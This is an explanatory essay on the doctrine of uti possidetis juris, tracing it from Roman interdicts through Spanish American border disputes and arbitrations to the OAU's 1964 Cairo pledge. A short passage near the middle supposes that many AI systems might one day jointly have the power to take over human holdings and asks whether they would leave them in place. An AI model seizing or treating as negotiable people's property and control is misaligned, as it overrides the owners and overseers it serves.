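# Uti possidetis juris: inherited borders in Spanish America, Africa and Yugoslavia, and the question of human holdings among AI systems

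## What uti possidetis juris means

Uti possidetis juris is a rule of international law about the borders of new states. When a colony or province becomes independent, its administrative boundary under the old sovereign becomes its international border, unless it and its neighbours agree otherwise. The Latin means roughly "as you possess under law". The Spanish American republics first relied on the rule after breaking away from Spain in the early nineteenth century. African governments pledged in 1964 to respect the borders they had at independence, and many lawyers came to treat that pledge as the same rule. In the early 1990s a European arbitration commission applied it to the republics of Yugoslavia. The phrase is much older than these uses, and its meaning had changed at least once before the Spanish American republics adopted it and shifted again in each later setting.

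### From a Roman farm to a peace treaty

The words come from a Roman court order about land. Roman law distinguished ownership from possession, which meant who was in fact on the land. Ownership could be very hard to prove, because for centuries the Romans had no system of written conveyances or land registration. So when two neighbours claimed the same farm, a magistrate called the praetor dealt with possession before ownership was tried. He issued an interdict, an order forbidding either neighbour to use violence against the other's possession of the land "as you now in fact possess it". *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century textbook by Gaius, explains that the order settled which of them would be plaintiff and which defendant in the coming trial over ownership.

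The praetor preferred whoever was in actual possession when he issued the order, unless that person had got the land from the opponent by force, by stealth or with the opponent's permission. This exception applied only between the two people in court, so a man who had thrown a third person off the land still won against his present opponent, and the third person had to bring his own case.

The winner did not become the owner, but he had the easier side in the next trial because his opponent had to prove ownership. If the proof failed, the winner kept the farm. The procedure also set the time at which possession counted. For land, this was the day of the order, but for movable things, Gaius records that the praetor preferred whoever had held the thing for the greater part of the past year.

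European diplomats later borrowed the phrase, and by the nineteenth century it stood for a rule about interpreting peace treaties. If a treaty did not mention an occupied town, the town stayed with the army that held it when the fighting stopped, and the former sovereign lost its claim. The praetor's order in Roman law had protected possession only until someone proved ownership, and it had not protected a party who took the land from his opponent by force. The treaty rule made possession permanent, even though the holder had normally taken the territory by force. Lawyers now doubt that this usage has outlived the United Nations Charter, which bans the use of force against another state's territory.

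### What "juris" changes

Both of these older senses depend on who occupies the land. Adding "juris" ("of law") makes the test legal right instead. The usual authority for the modern rule is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Frontier Dispute*, on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, in which the judges put legal title ahead of effective possession as the basis of sovereignty.

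*Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (Yusuf, 2013), written by a judge of the same court in a later West African case, cites a 1992 judgment for the point that "jus" here means the constitutional or administrative law of the state that ruled before independence. In Spanish America that meant the decrees by which the Spanish crown had divided up its possessions. A new republic could be sovereign over a forest where it had no soldiers or tax collectors, because the crown had assigned that forest to the province that became the republic. Brazil, which had been Portuguese, kept to the older sense, now called uti possidetis de facto, under which territory goes to whoever holds it.

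The rule turns administrative lines, which separate provinces, colonies or republics within one sovereign's territory, into international borders. An administrative line determines which governor collects a tax and which court hears a lawsuit. The sovereign can redraw it by decree, without any foreign government's consent. At independence, the same line gets border posts and an army on each side. In a passage of the 1992 judgment that Yusuf quotes, the judges described the rule as "investing as international boundaries administrative limits intended originally for quite other purposes".

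Putting law ahead of possession also helped protect the Spanish American republics from new European claims. Large parts of the continent had no Spanish settlers or officials. If title had depended on possession, a European power could have called such a region terra nullius, land that belongs to no state and that any state may acquire by occupying it. Under the old decrees, however, every region already belonged to one republic or another. Yusuf regards preventing such claims as the rule's primary purpose in Spanish America, and drawing boundaries between the republics as its second. The 1986 judges gave more weight to the second purpose and considered respect for the boundaries that existed at independence the essence of the rule. Crawford (2019) writes in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*, a chapter of a standard textbook, that no truly vacant territory remains on the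 surface of the earth. The threat of occupation has therefore gone, and the part of the rule still in use is the conversion of administrative lines into international borders.

A sovereign can move its internal boundaries at any time, so the rule also needs a critical date, the day whose boundaries count. This is normally the day of independence. The International Court of Justice compared the result to a photograph of the territory at that moment, and added that the rule "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". A province that lost a district to its neighbour twenty years before independence cannot get it back by pointing to older maps, and a government cannot improve its case by sending in the police the year after independence. In court, the old colonial decrees are evidence of where the line ran on the critical date, but they do not bind the new states as law.

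Lawyers also use "critical date" in other ways, and Crawford thinks general definitions of it probably mislead. One common use is to exclude acts that a government performed to help its own case after a dispute had begun. Its acts and admissions against its own interest after that date may still be used as evidence.

### Title, effectivités and one valley

Title is the legal right to a territory, as distinct from holding it. The word covers both the source of the right and its proof. The encyclopedia entry *Territory, Acquisition* (Kohen and Hébié, 2021) uses maps to show the difference. A map annexed to a treaty of cession is part of the treaty, and so part of the source. Without the treaty, the same map is only evidence, and its weight depends on its accuracy and who drew it.

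Title in this sense is also separate from private ownership. The Mundat Forest, for example, is French property under German sovereignty. Kohen and Hébié point out that a change of sovereign leaves private property rights in the land unchanged. Uti possidetis juris settles which state governs a valley but not who owns the farms there.

Lawyers distinguish title from effectivités, a French term for acts of administration by public authorities, such as taxing or policing, that are offered as evidence of a right to territory. Use by local people, such as herders grazing a valley for generations, generally counts for little because it is not an exercise of state power.

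Courts and textbooks still quote the 1986 judgment's scheme for dealing with title and effectivités together. In an invented case, Alta and Brisa were provinces of one empire, became independent on the same day, and both claim the valley between them. Under the scheme, the outcome depends on what their lawyers find in the imperial archives.

| Acts and title | What the lawyers find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
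| The acts match the title | A decree placed the valley in Alta, and Alta's officials taxed it | Alta has the valley. The tax rolls merely confirm a right it already had |
| The acts contradict the title | A decree placed the valley in Alta, but Brisa's officials taxed and policed it for forty years | Alta has the valley |
| No title exists | No decree or other legal act assigned the valley to anyone. Brisa's officials taxed it | The court must take Brisa's acts into account. With nothing on the other side, Brisa should win |
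| The title is unclear | A decree gave Alta the land "as far as the river". The river has two channels, with the valley between them, and Alta's officials always stopped at the nearer one | The officials' habits help to show what the decree meant in practice, which favours Brisa |

The word "juris" changes the outcome when acts contradict title. Under uti possidetis de facto, Brisa would win the valley because of its forty years there. It would also win under the old reading of peace treaties if its troops were in the valley when a war ended. A Roman praetor would probably have left Brisa in possession too, but only until a trial of ownership, which Alta could have won with its decree. The modern rule gives Alta the valley, so its result is closer to that of the Roman trial than to that of the interdict it is named after.

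Possession counts for more under this scheme than that case suggests. As Crawford summarises it, title prevails over possession, but where title is equivocal, possession under a claim of right matters. Colonial archives contain many equivocal titles, and in the 1986 case itself no surviving text described the whole boundary. Where the decrees don't settle the line, a court looks at evidence of possession, such as who collected the taxes, but only up to the critical date and only to establish where the line had been.

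### Finding a line and protecting it

People often confuse uti possidetis juris with territorial integrity, the rule that existing frontiers may be changed by consent but not by force. Uti possidetis juris determines where Alta ends on the day it comes into existence. Territorial integrity governs what Brisa may do about that frontier afterwards. If Brisa's army marches into the valley ten years later, it breaks the ban on force, but a court can't use that ban to work out whose valley it was to begin with. Territorial integrity also protects many frontiers that have nothing to do with uti possidetis juris, such as a line that two old states fixed by treaty.

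The 1986 judges blurred the distinction by finding uti possidetis juris implicit in a clause on territorial integrity in the charter of the Organization of African Unity, the association of independent African states. Yusuf objects that the Charter of the United Nations also protects territorial integrity, so by the same reasoning it must contain uti possidetis juris too, yet neither document deals with the subject. His logic seems right, since a duty to leave frontiers alone contains no method for locating them. He also cites a 1970 United Nations declaration that bars states from using force to settle territorial disputes. It makes no exception for the claimant with the better title, so Alta's decree would not entitle it to start a war over the valley.

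Consent can displace either rule. A frontier that is inviolable in law is still one that the two states can move together. Alta and Brisa may split the valley, trade it for something else, or ask an arbitrator to draw a fairer line. Once they have signed a boundary treaty, the treaty governs and the old decrees lose their importance. When Libya and Chad took their border to the International Court of Justice, the judges decided the case in 1994 on a treaty and saw no need to go into uti possidetis at all. The rule is therefore a default, the answer that applies when the parties have not agreed on another. (The Roman order was a default too. If the litigants agreed which of them should hold the farm, the praetor had nothing to decide.)

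Only the two governments have to consent. They don't have to ask the people of the valley, so critics argue that the rule conflicts with the right of peoples to self-determination. The 1986 judges conceded that at first sight the two principles conflict outright, but answered that African states had judged stability to be worth the sacrifice.

The International Court of Justice also gave stability as the purpose of the rule as a whole, which is meant to spare new states "fratricidal struggles" over their frontiers. That is a good reason to want everyone to follow the rule, but a much weaker reason for a government to follow it when it expects to win the struggle. Brisa already has officials in the valley and perhaps the larger army, so it gets nothing from the rule there. Why, then, did rival leaders in Spanish America, Africa and Yugoslavia end up accepting many lines that none of them had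 drawn?

The answer bears on whether AI systems would leave human holdings in place. Human holdings are whatever people, firms and states are recognised as owning or controlling, from land and money to companies and computing power. At some point, many AI systems with different aims might between them have the power to take these holdings over. None of the systems would have designed the existing division of holdings, but they might still keep it, for the same reasons that rival governments kept a former empire's boundaries.

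## Colonial law as title in Spanish America

Spain's mainland American empire broke up between 1810 and the mid-1820s, and the republics that replaced it had to decide on their borders. The only existing lines came from orders about courts, taxes and garrisons that the Spanish crown had issued over three centuries. The documents indicate that at independence the founders claimed their old provinces by name but put off deciding where the provinces ended. Governments began using the colonial decrees to draw actual borders about a generation later, and only selectively. This is a weaker version of the usual account, which holds that the republics agreed at the outset to keep the colonial lines, as uti possidetis juris requires.

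### Occupied in law

The best-known statement of the rule dates from 1922, a century after independence, when the Swiss Federal Council, Switzerland's government, arbitrated a dispute between Colombia and Venezuela. *The Swiss Decision in the Boundary Dispute Between Colombia and Venezuela* (Scott, 1922) translates the history that opens the council's award. The council explained that each republic had taken over the frontiers of the Spanish province it succeeded, so that "in law no territory of old Spanish America was without an owner". Spaniards had left much of this land unsettled and some of it unexplored, but the council wrote that the republics had agreed to treat all of it as occupied in law from the beginning. Each region belonged to the republic that had succeeded the province to which the old royal decrees assigned it.

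The formula ruled out claims by neighbours as well as by European powers. If Venezuelan settlers crossed into an empty district that a decree had given to New Granada (roughly today's Colombia), their farms gave Venezuela no right to it.

The rule's two purposes require different evidence. Excluding a European power requires showing only that the land belongs to one of the republics, whereas settling a dispute between two republics requires finding the decree that assigned the land to one of them.

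It is hard to tell how much the rule did to keep European powers out. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2006), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, know of no systematic evidence that the European powers accepted the argument. Few new claims came from outside the region after independence, apart from Spain's claim to the Chincha Islands in the 1860s and repeated attempts by the United States to expand. But the Monroe Doctrine, the United States' 1823 warning against new European colonies, dates from the same period, and nobody has found a way to separate its effect from the rule's.

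Under uti possidetis juris, the fiction that the republics already occupied everything also left indigenous peoples with no territory that could serve as a border. In 1814 the constitution of Popayán, a province in what is now Colombia, had still given the territory of one such people, the Andaquíes, as its eastern limit. *Uti possidetis, ita domini eritis* (Lorente Sariñena, 2016) points out that the republics enlarged themselves by revoking the treaties that Spain had made with Indian nations. *Indigenous Territories, Colonial Encounters, and Nation-State Boundaries in the Americas* (Simmons and Falleti, 2022) describes how the resulting borders cut through the lands of the Mapuche, the Guaraní, the Aymara and the Maya, among others. In the late nineteenth century the armies of Argentina and Chile conquered the south of the continent, which on paper already belonged to the two republics,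 in campaigns that Simmons and Falleti call genocidal. Much of the land went to army commanders and wealthy families.

### Provinces on top of provinces

To apply the rule between two republics, a lawyer must first know which Spanish colonial unit each succeeded. Lee (2024), in *Resources and Territorial Claims*, lists the units, not all of the same kind, that the South American states named as their predecessors.

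| Spanish unit | What it was | Republics that claimed to succeed one |
|---|---|---|
| Viceroyalty | The largest division, under a viceroy who represented the king | Argentina (Río de la Plata), Colombia (New Granada), Peru |
| Captaincy general | A province under a military governor, often fairly independent of the viceroy | Chile, Venezuela |
| Audiencia | The district of a high court that also had governing powers | Bolivia (Charcas), Ecuador (Quito) |
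| Intendancy | A smaller district for taxation and administration | Paraguay |

Some of these units lay inside others. The audiencia of Charcas and the intendancy of Paraguay both belonged to the viceroyalty of Río de la Plata. Argentina, as heir to the viceroyalty, and Bolivia, as heir to the audiencia, could therefore produce genuine Spanish orders covering the same territory. The rule itself does not settle which level of unit takes precedence.

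Even at the same administrative level, Spain drew different boundaries for military commands, courts and bishoprics, and the crown moved them by decree. In 1803 a royal order transferred the San Andrés islands and part of the Mosquito Coast, on the Caribbean side of Central America, from the captaincy general of Guatemala to the viceroyalty that became Colombia. When Colombia relied on this order after independence, Costa Rica and Nicaragua replied that the king had transferred only military command and left political authority with Guatemala.

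Other limits had never existed on the ground. When Philip II founded the audiencia of Quito in 1563, he listed its towns to the north and south, and gave its western limit as the Pacific and its eastern limit as "provinces as yet unpacified or undiscovered". Ecuador inherited this undefined eastern limit along with the towns. Spain never in practice governed Patagonia or the Chaco, the dry plain between Bolivia and Paraguay. According to Lalonde's *The role of the uti possidetis principle* (2015), the crown had not assigned some remote regions to any unit at all.

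That last case shows a gap in the Swiss formula, which relies on a decree for every region. Where no decree existed, the republics could still insist that the land was not open to Europeans, but they could not tell which of them owned it. The missing decrees had caused Spain no trouble because the king owned the land on both sides of every line.

### From Angostura to Lima

A firm starting point for the history of the rule is the law that the Venezuelan congress passed at Angostura in 1819 on the proposal of Simón Bolívar, who led the war against Spain in the north. The law united Venezuela and New Granada as the Republic of Colombia, which historians call Gran Colombia. It gave the new state the territory of the old captaincy general and the old viceroyalty, some 115,000 square leagues, "the exact boundaries of which shall be agreed under better circumstances". The Gran Colombian constitution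 of 1821 named the same two units. Some histories begin with a treaty of alliance that Venezuela and Cundinamarca, the province around Bogotá, signed in that city in May 1811, but this is a weaker starting point because both governments fell to Spanish armies within a few years.

Other founders also defined their territory by colonial units. The Mexican constitution of 1824 listed the provinces of the viceroyalty of New Spain and several neighbouring commands. The Central American constitution of the same year claimed the old kingdom of Guatemala, but in the same sentence it departed from the colonial map by excluding, "for the present", the Province of Chiapas, which had joined Mexico.

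Lalonde argues that clauses like these have been misread. In her view they apply the ordinary law of state succession, by which a new state takes over the territory of the unit it replaces, and do not determine that unit's boundaries. A republic could clearly be the heir of New Granada even if it was unclear which river marked New Granada's border. The Angostura law supports her reading, since it names the provinces and expressly postpones the question of boundaries.

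The treaties of the 1820s were not much more exact. In 1825, Gran Colombia and Central America guaranteed each other's territory as it had stood before the war of independence. In 1829, after a short war, Gran Colombia and Peru adopted the limits of the two old viceroyalties, subject to any changes they agreed on. The treaty from Bolívar's 1826 congress at Panama would have guaranteed the members' borders against one another only after they had settled them, and it did not refer to colonial lines. It failed because too few states ratified it.

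The first general statement of the rule came from a congress that met at Lima in 1847 and 1848. New Granada, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Chile signed a treaty of confederation there. Its seventh article provided that their borders should be those they had possessed at independence from Spain, unless the states concerned had made a special arrangement. This is the modern rule, including the exception for consent. Again, too few states ratified the treaty for it to take effect. The same happened to multilateral treaties in 1856 and 1865, and Hensel and colleagues find none in force on the subject until the 1930s.

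The Latin phrase is rare in the early texts. Lalonde found it in four of the more than eighty nineteenth-century Latin American constitutions she examined, all four of them Costa Rican, and in five of the 127 border treaties she consulted. Hensel and colleagues answer that the idea matters more than the name, and they cite another scholar's list of eighteen nineteenth-century border treaties between former Spanish colonies that refer to colonial lines. They seem right, because a treaty that adopts the limits of two viceroyalties applies the rule even if it doesn't use the phrase. But litigants did read the phrase back into older texts. In *Memorandum on Uti Possidetis*, written for an arbitration between Costa Rica and Panama, Moore (1913) complains that Colombia had made uti possidetis juris "the very foundation" of an earlier case against Costa Rica, although the words appeared nowhere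 in the treaties between the two countries.

Lorente Sariñena goes further and calls the inheritance of colonial boundaries largely a "retrospective fiction". After 1808, when Napoleon's invasion of Spain brought down royal authority, power in much of Spanish America passed to individual towns. New states formed as towns and provinces joined together or broke away. Quito's 1812 constitution described the state as a union of eight free provinces and did not mention former boundaries. She argues that the republics turned to a history of colonial territory to settle who should have what only after the fighting was over, at about the time of the Lima congress.

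This later origin also explains some oddities about the critical date. Lawyers settled on 1810 for South America and 1821 for Central America, as the last moments of unchallenged Spanish rule. But most of the South American territories were not yet independent in 1810. Many later came under the Spanish constitution of 1812, which greatly reformed local government, and the 1810 date leaves out that reform. Lalonde also found governments arguing from the uti possidetis of 1826, 1874 and 1880 instead of the conventional dates.

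### Why Spanish decrees could not bind Brazil

Brazil bordered most of the new republics and rejected their version of the rule, which rested on Spanish law. When the king of Spain moved a district from one viceroyalty to another, his order bound the officials of both because both served him. Such orders had never bound anyone in Brazil, which belonged to Portugal, and Spanish American independence did not change that. Yusuf quotes the jurist H. Accioly, who accepted that the former Spanish colonies could rely on the laws of their common mother country in disputes with each other, but held that titles based on those laws had no legal value against Brazil.

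A treaty between the Spanish and Portuguese crowns could have bound Brazil, but their treaties moved towards possession as the basis for the border. In 1494 they agreed on a dividing line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Moore explains that the line was useless because the two governments could not agree on the length of a degree, nobody had fixed the length of a league, and each side had settled land that the other thought its own. Wherever the line fell, either Portugal would have to give up part of Brazil or Spain would lose the Philippines. In the Treaty of Madrid of 1750, the two crowns abandoned the line and agreed to follow well-known rivers and mountains and otherwise to let each side keep what it held, apart from some exchanges.

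Brazil's neighbours preferred a later treaty, the 1777 Treaty of San Ildefonso. Brazil held that the 1801 war between Spain and Portugal had ended it. By independence Brazilians had moved far beyond the treaty lines, so uti possidetis de facto gave Brazil more land than any document would have. The republics resisted the rule for that reason, and because European powers could have used it just as easily.

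Brazil's position was self-serving but not arbitrary, because two claimants that have never had a common sovereign have no shared law to consult. Moore thought that in such cases the contestants often had to accept actual possession as "the only possible solution", not because they preferred it in theory.

Some Spanish American governments adopted Brazil's version when it helped their claims. *Uti Possidetis. Quo Vadis?* (Bartoš 1997) describes how a republic whose colonial officials had administered land beyond their legal boundaries would argue that uti possidetis meant actual administration at independence. The neighbour that had lost land would insist on the line in the decrees. Lalonde also found that governments chose whichever reading helped them in the dispute at hand.

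### Judges look for the line

The border dispute between Colombia and Venezuela was an unusually good test of the rule, because no arbitrator could have known the colonial archives better than Spain. In 1881 the two republics asked the Spanish crown to decide, as a judge applying law, where the border between its former provinces ran. By 1886 there was doubt that the documents would be enough, and the republics agreed that where the documents were unclear, the arbitrator could fix the line that seemed to fit them best. Spain gave its award in 1891, and even Spain could not establish the whole border on the law alone. The award divided the border into six sections. The parties had agreed on two, and Spain decided two on the law, one by discretion, and one partly by law and partly by discretion.

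The Swiss award of 1922 came out of the same dispute. By then the two governments were arguing about whether each could occupy the sections already settled or had to wait until surveyors had marked the rest. The council held that they could occupy the settled sections at once, and it did not need to search the colonial archives to decide that. The confident formula that lawyers quote is in the award's introduction.

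In 1933 a tribunal decided the border between Guatemala and Honduras. Both governments accepted the line of 1821 but disagreed about whether that meant the land each had actually held or the land each had a right to hold. The tribunal reasoned that neither province could have possessed anything against the king, who owned everything, so the only possession it could look for was administrative control "which rested on the will of the Spanish Crown". Royal orders and laws were the best evidence of that will. Where there were none, the tribunal could infer the crown's consent if a province's officials had acted in a district for years without any objection from the crown. Bartoš regards the test as a compromise between the legal and the factual versions of the rule.

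The evidence for much of the border was inconclusive, so the tribunal considered who had asserted authority over the land and who had settled it. Honduras lost its claim to the land between the Motagua river and British Honduras (now Belize) because Guatemala had repeatedly asserted authority there and Honduras had not opposed it. Elsewhere the tribunal took account of a protest against Honduran land grants by villagers north of the Río Frío, who said their forefathers had worked that mountain. It even held that settlement in good faith could outweigh an older historical claim. The two countries' arbitration treaty of 1930 allowed the tribunal to move the colonial line where either country had since acquired interests beyond it, and to award compensation.

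El Salvador and Honduras, which had fought a war of about four days in 1969, brought their border dispute to the International Court of Justice, and a chamber of the court ruled in 1992. Much of the evidence consisted of colonial grants of land to villages. The judges had to infer a provincial boundary from documents about who could farm or graze a particular hill, and sometimes a village in one province had received land in another. El Salvador also asked the judges to consider its crowded population and lack of natural resources. They refused because neither affected where a Spanish province had ended. They accepted acts of administration after independence as evidence to help confirm a line. Where there was no colonial evidence, they drew a fair line within the law, and on one stretch they relied on a boundary that the two countries had negotiated in 1869 but never ratified.

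If Lalonde is right, these cases are typical. She concludes that most tribunals asked to apply the rule lacked the information to do so, and instead decided by possession after independence, by fairness or by natural features such as rivers. In an arbitration between Bolivia and Peru, the arbitrator found that the evidence supported neither side's line. In cases like these, the decrees narrowed the range of possible borders, and later possession often determined which one was chosen.

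### Wars and claims

Wars later moved some of these borders. From 1879 to 1884 Chile fought Bolivia and Peru in the War of the Pacific, which began over a Bolivian tax on a Chilean nitrate company. Chile took the Litoral, Bolivia's only coast. Bolivia lost most of the Chaco to Paraguay in the war of 1932 to 1935. In the same years Colombia and Peru fought over Leticia, a town on the Amazon, and in 1941 Peru defeated Ecuador in a war over a much larger part of the Amazon basin.

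In both wars it lost, Bolivia believed that it had title to the disputed land, the Litoral and the Chaco, as heir to the audiencia of Charcas. But Spanish documents and maps had defined its borders with Chile and Paraguay only vaguely, so each side could argue that its own predecessor had explored and administered the land. Lalonde observes that the republics never let uti possidetis displace a boundary that came from revolution, force of arms or unequal bargaining. The Chilean jurist Alejandro Álvarez, who admired the rule, in 1909 called the wish to keep every state exactly as it had emerged from Spanish rule "no more than a noble ideal".

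Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Some count six exceptions to the rule, the last in 1941, and consider that a success over so long a period. Others think the rule caused many of the disputes it was meant to prevent. Hensel and colleagues tried to settle the question by comparing territorial claims between former Spanish colonies with all other territorial claims in the Western Hemisphere and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001. A territorial claim here means a case in which two governments officially claimed the same land. The researchers accounted for the value of the land, recent clashes over it, whether both claimants were democracies and how unequal they were in power.

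Claims between former Spanish colonies were somewhat more likely to lead to a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and troop build-ups as well as fighting, but this result is statistically firm in only one of the three versions of the researchers' model. In all three, the same claims were less likely to lead to a conflict with more than 100 battle deaths. The researchers also tested whether the rule grew stronger over time, which should have made conflict rarer after the Lima congress, the Swiss award, or 1951, when the charter of the Organization of American States came into force. They found no such change.

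This is weak support for the rule, because the former Spanish colonies had more in common than a doctrine about borders. Many were poor states with mountains or forest between their capitals, and that alone might have kept the death tolls down. The absence of any trend also counts against the rule, since a norm ought to have more effect as it gains acceptance. However, the study covers only claims that governments had already made, so its data would not show any effect the rule had in preventing claims.

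Lee divided South America into 7,544 squares, each 50 kilometres across, and recorded for every year from 1830 to 2001 whether two or more states disagreed about who owned each square. She then used Spanish administrative records to map the greatest extent of every colonial jurisdiction between 1701 and 1808. The maps showed where two jurisdictions had overlapped and where Spain had never governed in fact. Either condition more than doubled the chance that a square was disputed.

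She then grouped these squares with those within 50 kilometres of a colonial border. The group covers about 55 per cent of the continent but contained 90 per cent of the claims. In an average year, states were disputing 15.5 per cent of its squares. Her totals imply about 2 per cent for the rest of the continent.

Valuable resources don't explain the pattern. Squares with known minerals were 40 per cent less likely to be under claim than squares without them, and squares with oil were 52 per cent less likely. Lee attributes this to domestic quarrels over who would profit from such land, which make it harder for a leader to rally the country behind a claim. However, her data are also consistent with another explanation of the colonial gaps. Regions that Spain never governed were also remote and thinly settled, and a republic with no officials in a district may invite claims regardless of the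 old decrees.

### The value of a shared archive

Lee's figures show that few disputes arose where the colonial record was good. Over almost half the continent, no government had a decree it could cite against a neighbour, and governments seldom made claims there. Critics can use the same figures to argue that the rule bred disputes, because governments fought over the places where the record was worst.

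The main defence of the rule in Spanish America is that it limited the arguments a government could use, even though it did not settle where the border ran. A republic that wanted its neighbour's district had to produce a royal order, a land grant or a record of which governor had collected the taxes. It could not rely on having the larger population or the greater need, as El Salvador found in 1992. Both sides appealed to the laws of the same king, so each could check the other's documents and an outsider could judge between them. An arbitrator can decide what an order of 1803 meant much more easily than which of two nations deserves a coast. These governments could therefore send their disputes to the Spanish crown, the French president or the Swiss.

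Governments behaved as though the documents mattered. In the 1860s the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo noted that South American states settling their borders often had to consult archives in Spain, and more often still in Paris and London. Lorente Sariñena traces the new republics' national archives, and much of their early history writing, to the boundary question. She is scornful of the results as history, because each country's scholars looked for the past their government needed, but she does not deny that the rule may have helped keep the peace. She compares the colonial past it produced to a truth established in court, which has force because the parties accept it, whether or not a historian would. Gordon Ireland, who wrote territorial histories of the region in the 1930s and 1940s, described many borders that ended up very close to the Spanish ones.

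The defence has limits. Several pairs of governments disagreed for a century over the same documents. A state that expected to win a war could ignore the documents, as Chile did in the Litoral. The method also works only between heirs of the same sovereign. The republics shared no such documents with Brazil, and Brazil's borders mostly came to follow the land Brazilians already held.

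## The OAU's 1964 pledge to respect borders at independence

In December 1958 nationalists from across Africa met in Accra, the capital of newly independent Ghana, for the All-African People's Conference. According to Mulugeta's *Continental pan-Africanism*, Ghana's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, ran the conference with the writer George Padmore. The delegates denounced the "artificial frontiers" that imperial powers had drawn through African peoples, and called for "the abolition or the adjustment of such frontiers at an early date". In July 1964 African heads of state met in Cairo as the Organization of African Unity (OAU) and pledged to respect those frontiers.

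This reversal came partly from a change in who was speaking. Most delegates to the people's conference came from colonies without their own governments. Small (2017), in *An unintended legacy*, notes that eight independent states, which also met in Accra in 1958, endorsed respect for the territorial integrity of all nations. By 1964 many of the colonies had also become states, whose leaders now had territory to lose.

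### Union or separate states

Nkrumah wanted a single African government, under which borders between the old colonies would hardly matter. He also feared what he called balkanisation, the splintering of Africa into small, weak states that foreign powers could dominate. Ghana's borders cut through 17 major peoples, and in 1957 his government banned tribal flags. He disliked the colonial borders but preferred them to a larger number of smaller ethnic states.

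The mineral-rich province of Katanga tested these views in 1960, when it tried to secede from the Congo soon after the country's independence from Belgium. Nkrumah told the United Nations that the Congo was "one and indivisible", and Ghana was among the first countries to send troops to the UN force there. Almost 20,000 personnel from 30 countries joined them over the next four years. Small considers the operation a crucial precedent because it showed that the UN would authorise force to stop a former colony from breaking up. Around the same time, however, Nkrumah claimed the south-eastern corner of Côte d'Ivoire and called for Togo to join Ghana, both on grounds of tribal unity.

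African governments had by then split into two camps over continental union. The Casablanca group, which included Ghana, Guinea, Mali and Morocco, wanted political integration first. The larger Monrovia group wanted sovereign states to co-operate and grow closer gradually. A conference at Lagos in 1962 proclaimed respect for existing borders, which suited the Monrovia group's plan because sovereign states must know that the others accept their existence before they can co-operate.

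The two camps met at Addis Ababa in May 1963 to found the OAU. In his speech there, reprinted in the African Union's *AU Echo* (2023), Nkrumah said that almost every African state had a frontier problem. He predicted that these disputes would lead to war as industry grew, as they had in Europe. He argued that only union could prevent this, by making the boundaries "obsolete and superfluous". He asked for a common defence, foreign policy, citizenship and currency, and suggested Bangui or Leopoldville as the capital. He warned that a looser body modelled on the Organization of American States would leave weak members at the mercy of strong ones.

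Few of the others agreed. Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, the prime minister of Nigeria, said that only a very few speakers had supported political union. But nobody defended the way Europeans had drawn the borders. The host, Emperor Haile Selassie, called them "artificial and arbitrary". The leaders who wanted to keep the borders based their case on what had happened since they were drawn.

Balewa argued that the separate territories had existed for more than sixty years, and that any African country that disregarded this might bring trouble to the continent. Nigeria therefore recognised every existing boundary and the right of even the smallest states to exist. Modibo Keita, the president of Mali, went further, arguing that colonial rule had allowed nations to form. He said that about ten peoples lived in Mali and that many of them also lived in neighbouring countries, so a Mali for only one people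 would have many problems with its neighbours. He wanted every member to renounce territorial claims, which he called a kind of "black imperialism", and to sign a non-aggression pact. Philibert Tsiranana of Madagascar, an island with no land borders, warned that redrawing the map by race, religion or language would erase several states.

Leaders could support African union without opposing the inherited borders, as Keita did. Mali belonged to the Casablanca group, and its constitution allowed it to give up sovereignty to an African organisation. Yet Keita asked for "maintenance of the present frontiers" as a condition of unity, since governments that feared losing territory would not pool their power. Nkrumah wanted union first and expected it to end that fear.

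The summit's charter followed the Monrovia group's position. Article III committed members to respect each state's sovereignty and territorial integrity. In Article XIX, which Cervenka (1974) quotes, they pledged to settle disputes peacefully and to set up a commission for mediation, conciliation and arbitration. The charter did not mention colonial borders. Nkrumah signed it reluctantly, and Small thinks he probably accepted stable states as a step towards the union he still wanted.

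### The Cairo resolution

In October 1963 two members, Algeria and Morocco, went to war over their desert border, then agreed at Bamako on 30 October to stop. An Organization of African Unity (OAU) commission recommended that the two governments form a joint body to find a solution. Early in 1964 Ethiopia and Somalia were fighting too. In February the OAU's ministers called on both governments to negotiate and to stop insulting each other in the media, and asked other African states to help make the ceasefire hold.

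The heads of state met in Cairo from 17 to 21 July 1964. Their resolution on border disputes has six introductory clauses and two that contain commitments. The wording below comes from the Organization of African Unity's *Resolutions Adopted by the First Ordinary Session of the Assembly* (1964).

| Clause | Content | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory 1 | Border problems are a "grave and permanent" cause of dissension | The leaders did not expect the disputes to fade by themselves |
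| Introductory 2 | Outsiders are manoeuvring to divide African states | Quarrels between members would help foreign powers |
| Introductory 3 | Borders on the day of independence "constitute a tangible reality" | The leaders accepted the borders as a fact, without calling them just |
| Introductory 4 | A Committee of Eleven is studying further measures for African unity | The hope of closer union remained alive |
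| Introductory 5 | Members must settle all disputes peacefully and "within a strictly African framework" | Disputes could continue, but without force or outside powers |
| Introductory 6 | Members have already promised to respect the principles in Article III of the charter | The new pledge builds on an existing one |
| Commitment 1 | Members reaffirm strict respect for those principles | These include sovereignty and territorial integrity |
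| Commitment 2 | Members pledge "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence" | This is the new undertaking |

Two other decisions from the same session help show what the heads of state intended. They referred Ghana's proposal for a union government to the OAU's specialised commissions for study. They also took up a border dispute between Ghana and Upper Volta, and recommended direct talks to find "a mutually acceptable solution". If they had thought the new pledge settled where borders ran, they could have told the two countries to apply it instead.

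The resolution has no rule for settling such a disagreement. It does not direct states to colonial decrees, rank decrees above actual administration or name a judge. The Lima treaty of 1848 had not done so either, but the Spanish American republics at least shared a former king, whose orders could serve as evidence. The states at Cairo had emerged from several empires, except for Ethiopia and Liberia, which had never been colonies.

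### The Somali and Moroccan objections

Aden Abdulla Osman, the president of Somalia, had put his country's case at Addis Ababa the year before. He argued that leaving all borders as they were would condone acts that everyone in the hall knew to be unjust. He also called it defeatist, because it assumed that Africans could not solve African problems, and short-sighted, because disputes that governments avoided would go on damaging relations between them.

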